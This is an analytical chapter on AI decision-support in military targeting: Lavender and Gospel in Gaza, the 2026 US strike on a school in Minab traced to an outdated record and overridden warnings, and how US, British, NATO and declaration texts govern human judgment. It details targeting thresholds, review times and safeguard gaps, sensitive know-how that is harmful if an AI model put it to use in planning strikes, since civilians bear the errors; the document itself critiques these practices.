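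The reports concern the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a tool that suggests buildings and other physical objects that may have a military use, and Lavender, which deals with people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described software that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on their resemblance to known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the software marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

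About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Strikes on houses still required a look at collateral damage.

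If that account is accurate, the check had almost no value as a human approval gate. It could catch a woman marked by mistake, but would pass every civilian man the software had wrongly marked. Even the bad reviewer in the earlier strike example caught one civilian object in ten. The officers also said their superiors had told them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, so the problem isn't quite automation bias, and better training or a clearer display wouldn't fix it.

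### The military's denial, and the later reporting

The Israeli military rejects these claims. In its reply to the Guardian newspaper, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI that predicts whether someone is a terrorist. IDF (2024), a longer account last updated in October 2026, describes both tools as aids for analysts. Under the military's rules, an analyst must independently examine the basis of a suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander must decide on the strike. The rules also prohibit treating someone as a target solely because their name is in Lavender.

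Some of the military's own statements seem hard to reconcile with this. In November 2023 it acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to the AI Incident Database. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described software that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he told the audience, adding that people make the final decisions. The tool he described was first used in 2021, and he didn't name Lavender in the quoted parts. Still, ranking people this way seems to be a form of prediction.

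*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, gives a more mixed account of the checks. It drew on documents and on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous. Vetting a recommendation from either tool could take from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and the military cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation, and another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

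Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they write that the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were likely incorrect, and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The Post's reporting undercuts the idea that 20 seconds was the normal check throughout the war. But it also supports the worst part of the +972 account, because its sources also describe checking only that the target was male. Both accounts could be true if practice differed between units and weeks.

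The Post describes a targeting centre with about 300 soldiers working around the clock. If each had spent eight hours a day only vetting names, together they could have checked 37,000 names in about 40 minutes at 20 seconds per name, in under a day at three minutes per name, or in 77 days at five hours per name. So if the military worked through a list of that length early in the war, long checks must have been rare. Alternatively, it may never have vetted most of the list.

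Even the smaller change, from two confirmations to one, could let many more wrong names through. If each piece of intelligence independently fails to expose one wrong name in five, 40 out of 1,000 wrong names would get past two checks and 200 would get past one.

### What is on record

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found that most public information about these tools in Gaza came from +972 Magazine and Local Call. Fortune (2024) reported that +972 had also shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not fully independent confirmation. The Post added new sources, but it too relied heavily on people it couldn't name, because describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel. The main claims therefore have quite different support:

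| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military uses both tools in intelligence work | The IDF confirms it |
| The Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023 | A military press release, as The Washington Post reports |
| Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants | Unnamed sources in both investigations; the IDF denies using AI to make such predictions |
| Lavender marked 37,000 people | Four unnamed sources of +972 Magazine; the military denies that a kill list exists |
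| About 10% of the names were wrong | Unnamed sources' description of an internal sample |
| At times the only check was that the target was male | Unnamed sources in both investigations; the military's rules forbid it |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | One unnamed officer, in +972 Magazine |

The military's denial is partly about what its procedures require, whereas the sources describe what some units did. Some analysts may not have followed the rule requiring independent examination in October 2023, and a few officers' accounts may not hold for every targeting cell. If the military kept records of how long each file was open and what the analyst looked at, they would settle much of the disagreement.

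The 10% error rate is an estimate from a sample of "several hundred" names. If the sample had 400, which is a guess, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%, or between 2,600 and 4,800 of the 37,000 people listed. The check also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its armed wing. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the people checking the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified.

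Even if the name was correct, a strike could hit the wrong person. The officers told +972 Magazine that a common mistake was to bomb whoever was carrying a Hamas member's phone after he had given it to a son, a brother or someone else.

### The threshold is a policy choice

The army chose the score at which a person went on the target list, and the officer who described the 20-second check said the list's length depended on that threshold. On days without enough targets, he said, the army attacked at a lower threshold, under constant pressure to produce more. At times it also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then began to return police officers and civil defence staff.

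The effect of lowering the bar follows from simple addition. If p is the probability that a listed person really is a militant, then

expected number of wrong names = sum of (1 − p) over everyone on the list.

A lower threshold only adds people, so this sum can't fall. If the scores are any good, the people it adds are also more likely to be civilians than those already listed. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a city where software has scored every adult:

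| Lowest score on the list | Names | Wrong names | Share of the list that is wrong | Share of the newly added names that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 3% |
| 85 | 2,000 | 130 | 6.5% | 10% |
| 70 | 3,500 | 460 | 13% | 22% |
| 50 | 6,000 | 1,460 | 24% | 40% |

A commander who lowers the threshold from 70 to 50 gets 2,500 more names, 1,000 of them civilians, even though the software scores people as accurately as before. An accuracy figure measured at the old threshold no longer applies, so a 90% result from a sample taken at that threshold can't justify strikes on people whose scores were too low to be included in it.

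As in the earlier strike example, the threshold also implies how bad one error is compared with the other. If the scores are accurate probabilities and nobody checks the names, a commander who sets it at 95 treats wrongly marking a civilian as 19 times as bad as missing a militant, and lowering it to 50 treats the two errors as equally bad. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the threshold as arguably the point where human involvement matters most, and warns that a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. If Kahn and colleagues are right that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted, the commanders are more responsible for the wrong names, because they chose how many to tolerate.

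Even a perfect list would leave the people around each target at risk. Two sources told +972 Magazine that in the first weeks of the war, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom Lavender marked. The military denies using blanket limits and says it assesses every strike individually. If the sources are right, 100 strikes on such militants from a list with a 10% error rate would target about ten wrong people, while the rules would have allowed up to 1,500 or 2,000 other civilian deaths. Commanders can set such a limit without AI, and in this case it could affect civilians far more than Lavender's accuracy.

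## The strike on a school in Minab: warnings that were overridden

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. American targeting records listed the building as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although it had been a school for about a decade. The basic error is much clearer here than in Gaza, where people still dispute how the software worked and how closely anyone checked it. It is less clear why none of the safeguards caught the error.

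Almost everything known about that comes from officials who spoke anonymously. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not published its report by mid-October, when The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to delay it further. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes were still undisclosed. President Trump told reporters in June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026).

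Counts of the dead also differ. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. Aydogan (2026) cites Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, 182 in total. According to Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, the local prosecutor lowered the official figure in April from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total at no more than 168. The prosecutor treated 168 as the earlier count of everyone killed, so the reported figure of 168 children may have been a count of all the dead.

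### How the record went out of date

The school building was originally part of the Guard's compound. The New York Times compared satellite images and found that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted play areas on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. The school also had a website and a Google Maps listing, according to the Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*.

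An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, while other accounts mention only a note about changes at the site. The note went into a tool with no link to the official targeting database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

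The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) therefore gave US Central Command a record that labelled the school as a military target, and officers there used it to set the coordinates. When the DIA's data are old, officers are supposed to check them against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times that they didn't yet know why nobody had done so. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China.

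NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises a later New York Times report that the planners' satellite imagery was seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which already showed the painted walls and a football pitch. The planners' imagery may have been older than reported, or the people who viewed it may not have recognised the building as a school. The second possibility would be worse, because a rule about the age of images would not fix it.

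The Decoder reports that several reviews of the building led to no change in the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Kaine complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a target after the analyst raised concerns (Kaine, 2026). A reviewer who only checks that the old file is complete can approve it every year without learning anything new about the building.

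### Warnings without consequences

In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's own systems had warned commanders about old data. According to Aydogan, CNN's three sources said that the platform used to develop targets had built-in alerts to re-verify certain records, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so out of "expediency", because the military was rushing to build target lists at the start of the war, according to Straight Arrow News. The two also said that the decision to proceed despite the alerts directly contributed to the school strike.

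Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones, such as the compound in Minab, largely unverified. This order has some logic because missile launchers, unlike naval bases, can move overnight, but analysts who check only for movement will miss a building that has become a school.

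US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. CNN repeated it nine days later, writing that commanders bypassed warnings about potential targets and approved strikes "including one that hit the school". That wording strongly suggests, but does not prove, that this building's own record carried a warning. The published Pentagon report would presumably settle the point.

If CNN's sources are right, the process included a signal of uncertainty and required human approval, yet the strike went ahead. The warning apparently did not change what approval required, so a commander could approve a flagged record much like any other. An abstaining system would not have listed the building as a target until someone checked it. A deferring system would have sent the record to a particular imagery analyst and kept the building off the list in the meantime. The platform instead labeled the building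 "military" with a warning that the label was old, and left busy people to decide whether that mattered.

The warning also contained less information than the Pentagon had. It flagged the record as needing a check but left out the 2019 note's description of what had changed. A message reading "an analyst thinks this is a school" would have been much harder to ignore. No public account gives the number of flagged records, but if there were hundreds, commanders had little reason to stop at this one and could quickly have developed alarm fatigue.

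Even so, age alone can be a good reason to hold fire. Suppose, with an invented rate, that one fixed military site in 100 turns civilian each year. If a record was certainly right when an analyst wrote it, the chance that it is still right after n years is 0.99ⁿ:

| Age of the record | Chance that the site is still military | Sites that have turned civilian, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99% | 1 |
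| 5 years | 95% | 5 |
| 7 years | 93% | 7 |
| 10 years | 90% | 10 |

In the earlier strike example with invented losses, an unreviewed strike required 99% confidence if a perfect reviewer was available and about 95% if no reviewer was. At this rate of change, any record more than a year old should go to review. Once a record is more than five years old, holding fire is better than striking even if no reviewer is available. A slower rate would allow more time, but someone has to estimate the rate before a commander can use a warning about a record's age to decide what to do.

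Commanders had a reason to hurry. Officials told Bloomberg that the opening strikes were meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that sites belonging to the Guard's navy were high on the target list. The attackers might have lost the advantage of surprise if they had paused for long. But the United States chose when to start, and Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit targets planned in advance is different from having to respond to an attack without time to plan.

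The Associated Press counted at least five buildings hit in the compound. Commanders could also have left out one that needed checking and struck the others, without losing much surprise. They could have left that building for a later wave, since it couldn't move and The New York Times found that the base was hit again within about two hours.

Checking the targets would have taken effort, but it was feasible. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending 20 minutes on a new image of each would have taken about 333 hours, as in the earlier review example, or two eight-hour shifts for 21 analysts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's commands. A thorough review takes longer than 20 minutes, but an analyst could have seen the fence, three public entrances and football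 pitch without one.

The legal consequences of the warnings are still in dispute. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, which appeared before CNN's report, argued that failing to verify the building's status would itself break the law of war, but that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the wrong label. A warning that a record is old comes closer to that, but it isn't a specific warning that the label is wrong. In September a UN fact-finding mission went further, finding that the failure to verify "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

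### What people expected Maven to notice

In September, Bloomberg published the fullest account of the internal investigation, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials who took part described an accumulation of small failures and missed opportunities. They blamed gaps in the information about the site, an order for an overwhelming assault that left less time to finalise targets, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI.

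The military loaded records of the school and other possible targets into the targeting software Maven. The school was among the recommended targets for the first day, officials said. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it remains unclear why, NDTV reports. This was apparently not one of Maven's functions. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data that go into Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software.

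Some people seem to have taken the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data were sound, which differs from the usual automation bias of trusting a system's advice. Participants in the experiment on prescribing software described earlier similarly missed errors that the software did not flag, but that software was designed to give warnings. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some of Central Command's staff relied on a check that did not exist.

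Even if Palantir's statement is true, the design could still mislead users. Two people familiar with the company's contracts told Bloomberg that users often understand such tools differently from what the contracts specify. A targeting analyst has probably never read the contract, and could naturally assume that over 150 sources combined into one picture have been compared with each other. The military could have prevented this misunderstanding through training, and Palantir could have helped by showing beside each target when it was last checked. No public report describes what Maven's users saw next to the school's record.

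Earlier, in March, officials had told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they saw as a human error common in war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign blamed the analysts who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school.

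These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In all of them, people created the wrong label and failed to correct it. Bloomberg's sources add that some people checked less carefully because they wrongly thought software was checking for them. The later account deserves more weight here because its sources worked on the investigation, whereas the March sources had only preliminary findings or a partial view. Still, officials under investigation have reasons to spread the blame to a supplier or to Hegseth's staff cuts, and outsiders cannot compare their account with the report.

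Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's. If the targeting systems displayed warnings about old records, it seems odd that staff needed Maven to find them. The warnings may have appeared in the databases but not been carried into Maven with the records, or commanders may have received them while more junior staff did not. Common Dreams, summarising CNN, writes that senior officials received messages about the target list, which fits the second explanation slightly better.

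The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the warnings were lost on the way into Maven, something like Reed's proposed standard, under which every record carries its uncertainty from system to system, would address the fault directly. If commanders saw the warnings and went ahead anyway, they would have ignored better tags too.

### The functions added to Maven afterwards

Palantir has since changed Maven so that it can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to Hindustan Times, which attributes the description to a source in Bloomberg's report. Hindustan Times also says the new tools flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. Some of Central Command's staff had reportedly assumed that Maven already did something similar.

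Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the share of wrong targets that the functions catch, the number of false alarms, or what happens to a target after a flag. Bloomberg reported in October that further civilian-casualty incidents had occurred in recent months, but didn't report whether the new functions had examined any of those targets. The incidents and Palantir's description are therefore not enough to establish whether the functions work.

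A moderately good version could still be useful. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the software flags eight of them along with 5% of the correct ones. Only 14% of the roughly 58 flagged targets would be wrong, but checking all 58 for 20 minutes each would take about 19 hours, compared with 333 for the whole list. However, the two wrong targets that the software missed would appear to have passed an extra check, so people may look at them less closely than before.

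Whether the software would have recognized the school depends on the data it can read. If it reads only MIDB, it will find the same old label and nothing that contradicts it. With access to the 2019 note, a map service or a recent image, it has a good chance of recognizing the school. The Decoder mentions targeting experts who want an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch. An enemy could exploit this comparison by marking a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should lead to a check and not automatically remove the target.

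The Pentagon could test all of this before another war. It could take old target lists, add sites known to have changed use, and measure how many of them the software flags. It should then give the flagged list to officers working under a deadline, because CNN's sources describe commanders overriding warnings, and a test of the software alone would miss that failure.

### The safeguards one by one

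The reports allow a tentative verdict on each kind of safeguard:

| Safeguard | At Minab | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on input data | An analyst noticed the change, but the note never reached the targeting database | Worked once, then had no effect |
| Abstention | No report describes software that refused to list an outdated record | Apparently absent |
| Deferral | Alerts asked for a new check, but apparently nobody had to finish one before the strike | Incomplete |
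| Human approval gate | Commanders approved the strike, reportedly despite warnings about old data | Present, and let the error through |
| Supervision with a veto | Nobody watching knew that the target was a school, as far as the reports show | Could hardly have helped |
| Limits on permitted actions | The no-strike list protects schools, but it was out of date | Present, but only as good as its data |
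| Logging for later audit | Investigators could trace the old record | Could help only after the strike |

Intelligence vetting might have provided the missing deferral, but doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but that it isn't clear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. If vetting took place, the failure is more troubling, because the agencies would have examined the target and still missed the school.

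The people who approved the strike had the authority to stop it but did not know that the building was a school. An official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know this either. The commander's lawyers also lacked this information. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the DIA's old label would not have exposed the error. Another approver would therefore have helped little without a new photograph or access to the 2019 note.

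More reviewers with different evidence might have helped, but the Pentagon had recently cut many of its reviewers. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the administration eliminated around 90% of the Pentagon's programme to reduce civilian harm, which once had about 200 staff. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a handful of posts to help with the war. Officials told Bloomberg that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the school before the strike. Such a review wasn't mandatory, but they thought it could have reduced the risk.

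Ten people dividing 1,000 targets among them could have spent 20 minutes on each in a little over four eight-hour days, while one person would have needed about 42. The team might still have missed the school if they had relied on the same records. But these specialists had reason to look for schools and clinics near military sites, which is a different task from confirming that a military site is on the list.

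The cuts also stopped the Pentagon's civilian protection center from working on updates to the no-strike list, according to Wes Bryant, who worked there. He told the Associated Press that people at the center already knew the list was out of date. An outdated list weakens any software that depends on it. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, for example, would have found nothing near the compound if the school was missing from the list and from the customer's other data.

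A better-calibrated model would not have prevented the strike either. Even perfectly calibrated aerial-image software would have classified the building as part of a base with high confidence if it had used an image from before the conversion. A veto would have been even less likely to help. Accounts put the number of missiles at two or three, and Airwars reports that a teacher who survived said the second hit less than a minute after the first. That would have been too little time for anyone to see the damage from the first missile and stop the next.

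Investigators learned from the records fairly quickly. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that two stages of damage assessment had indicated American responsibility within a week. The third stage, when analysts normally examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Logs can prevent further mistakes only if the people planning strikes learn what they contain. But CNN's sources said that Central Command shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, even though it could have helped commanders who were still ordering strikes.

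Of these safeguards, a hold on old records would probably have had the best chance of preventing the strike, provided that releasing it required new evidence. A commander could still override the hold, but only for a named target and with a stated reason. Ticking a box marked "reviewed" would not be enough to release it, since the school had reportedly passed several reviews already. Requiring a photograph from the past month would at least have given someone a chance to see the football pitch.

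### What one strike can establish

If CNN's sources are right, this case alone disproves the claim that a warning plus a human decision is enough to stop a bad strike. It also points to a broken connection between the analyst's tool and the targeting database. That fault is worth fixing even if it rarely matters, because it could also hide changes in how other buildings are used.

The Minab strike can't show how often the safeguards fail. In April the White House claimed that all of the roughly 13,000 targets struck by then were legitimate military ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Nobody outside the military knows how many of those targets' records carried warnings, how many flagged targets commanders dropped, or how many other strikes hit the wrong kind of building. A mistaken strike on an empty clinic may never be counted, because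 it is less likely to be investigated than a strike on a school full of children. If a warning prevented a strike on another school, that would not have made the news either.

The causes are also hard to separate. The rush, the staff cuts, the old database and the reliance on Maven were all present that day, and there is no similar campaign to compare it with in which only one of them was different. This kind of error can also happen without AI. In 1999, the CIA gave the military wrong targeting data based on outdated maps, and planners who assumed the agency had verified the site ordered a strike that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, according to The New York Times. Removing Maven would therefore not remove the risk, though Maven may have made it worse by speeding up the work and leading people to assume it had checked the target.

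The Pentagon probably has much of the evidence needed to assess the warnings and the checks. For every target struck on the first day, it could list the age of the record, whether a warning was attached, whether anyone looked at a new image, and what later images showed about the building's use. Comparing error rates for flagged and unflagged targets would show whether the warnings were informative. Comparing error rates for flagged targets that got a new check and those that didn't would give some idea of what the checks achieved, although commanders may have chosen the more doubtful targets for checking. The Pentagon could publish both comparisons without identifying any site.

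## What government rules require, and the dispute over speed

Intelligence procedures, not a rule about AI, required officers to check old targeting data against newer images before the Minab strike. The best-known American rule on AI in war doesn't cover the kind of software that recommended the school as a target. Democratic governments have published many other texts on military AI, and most include a promise about human judgment, control or responsibility. Outsiders can check whether a government's forces keep that promise only if the text also names something observable, such as a test, a signature, a switch or a log.

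### What Directive 3000.09 requires of weapons

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The central requirement of the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises US lawmakers, a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The requirement therefore doesn't amount to a human in the loop. In June 2026, a Pentagon official claimed nearly the opposite, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text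 supports the Congressional Research Service's reading, because it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. US policy doesn't prohibit these weapons, as the Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

The directive requires the armed services to test weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get more input from an operator. This rule combines a limit on permitted actions with deferral. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After fielding, the services must watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests, a sensible precaution against distribution shift. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three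 before fielding.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior approvals when the military need is urgent. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need these approvals, though they still need testing. The Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit that description. The exemption is understandable, since such weapons mostly shoot at missiles and a late shot can be fatal. But it also means that review is lighter where operators have the least time to veto a shot.

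The directive sets no numerical threshold. It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" and designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The Department of Defense makes its research and engineering chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and that office may have set figures outside the directive.

### Why decision-support software falls outside it

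The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and officials generally treat software like Maven as excluded. The boundary is not entirely clear, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if it uses autonomy to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator or rank the selected ones, and Maven does similar work. The services must test that function against realistic enemy countermeasures if it is built into a missile battery, but they may not have to if it runs on a separate platform that sends its results to the battery, even though a wrong label could cause the same strike.

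CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links detection to attack as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A broad definition would close the gap, but it could also require a weapons review for routine changes to a map or database. A narrower option would be to apply the directive's testing rules to any software that proposes, ranks or clears targets, whatever the Pentagon calls it.

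The directive has explicit testing rules for AI in weapons, so NOTUS overstates the gap when it reports that the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI. The Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles in 2020 that apply to all its AI. They call for testing within defined uses, auditable methods and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A Pentagon memo in 2021 added six tenets, including real-time monitoring.

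The tenets are weaker than a directive. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials from four of the ten projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials from three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to estimate a rate for the rest. Still, a force needs monitoring to discover that its classifier has stopped working in a new theatre. In 2023 the office that helps staff follow the tenets was authorised to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts.

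### The American texts of 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that would make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". In it, he directs the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Like the costs in Chow's rule, this is a judgement about which error is worse, but it has no numbers and covers the whole department.

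In April, the military revised its targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, so people would be able to veto an action but would no longer have to approve it first. The passage is in a chapter on the future, so it doesn't authorise this change now. The same chapter also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", which might remove even the veto.

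Other parts of the doctrine are more cautious. It tells the military to avoid over-relying on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says automation is no replacement for human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't provide any. These provisions don't specify how long an officer should spend on a target or what to do when the software reports 60% confidence.

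President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 5 June 2026) applies to decision support as well as weapons. It orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as being able to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A system that acts first and lets a person correct it afterwards could meet that definition, so the definition doesn't require human approval beforehand. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the sentence that does so refers to obligations on censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, and doesn't mention mistaken targets.

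Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. That seems right about the emphasis, although the memorandum also orders work that could strengthen the rules. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and gave other officials 90 days to issue a policy on governing AI in national-security systems, with reporting requirements. Either the methods or the policy could close much of the gap for decision support if it required testing under realistic conditions. A classified annex was also due within 90 days, so outsiders may never see some of the rules.

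Hegseth had the same 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and must then review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, had asked Hegseth in June about the gap in the directive, specifically how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, and that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law. The Senate's draft defence bill that month would have banned using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but again did not define those levels.

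### Britain, NATO, Israel and the Political Declaration

Britain's Ministry of Defence published five principles for military AI in 2022, and in 2024 it issued a directive, JSP 936, on how its programmes should apply them. The principles require clear human responsibility, a defined means of human control throughout a system's life, and regular testing. For weapons that identify, select and attack targets, British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as open to interpretation as the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

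In British targeting practice, according to the defence commentary site War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A commander who gets both answers separately can see that a lawful strike may still be a bad idea. But both advisers rely on the same description of the target, so the arrangement protects better against poor judgement than against errors in that description.

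In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for AI in general, including decision support. They require testing within well-defined uses, traceable methods, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not specify a test that a system must pass, and member states run most of the systems themselves.

Israel's rules, described earlier, are more specific about decision support. They require an analyst to examine the evidence independently, and then an intelligence officer and a commander to decide separately. An inspector could check each step. But if the unnamed sources in press investigations are right, some checks fell far short of what the rules require, so the precise wording made the breach easier to identify but didn't prevent it.

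The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding, but dozens of states have endorsed it. It explicitly addresses decision-support systems and automation bias. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve AI so that they understand its limits, can judge when to use it, and are less prone to automation bias.

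An inspector could easily confirm from an attendance list that the training took place, but the list would not show whether it worked. In the experiments described earlier, seeing a system's errors during training made people check it more, while the benefit of general teaching about AI was much less certain. A stronger provision would commit states to measuring how many planted errors their trained staff catch.

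| Text | Human approval of each target | Testing in realistic conditions | Reported confidence | Means of switching off | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (weapons only) | No, though a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets an operator selected | Yes | No, only system status | Yes | Auditable technology and data collection, but no log of each decision |
| US memorandum, June 2026 | No | Testing, with conditions left open | No | "Corrective action" | No |
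| British principles, 2022 | No | Regular testing, with conditions left open | No | A defined means of human control | No |
| NATO principles, 2021 | No | Testing within defined uses | No | Yes | Traceable methods, but no log of each decision |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No | Testing within defined uses | No | Yes, as an example of a safeguard | Auditable methods and documents, but no log of each decision |

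None of these texts sets a numerical threshold for confidence, error or coverage. A single threshold for every use would be a mistake, because the right one depends on how bad each error is and whether a competent reviewer is available. A rule could instead require every programme to record its own threshold, who approved it and the test results behind it. None of the texts requires this either, so a force could lower a threshold from 95 to 50 without breaking any of them.

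The missing column for confidence also matters, because a status display may show that the software is running normally even when it is giving a cloudy image an overconfident label. Where a rule requires no log of each decision, an investigator has to reconstruct from memory how long an officer looked at a file and which warnings appeared.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

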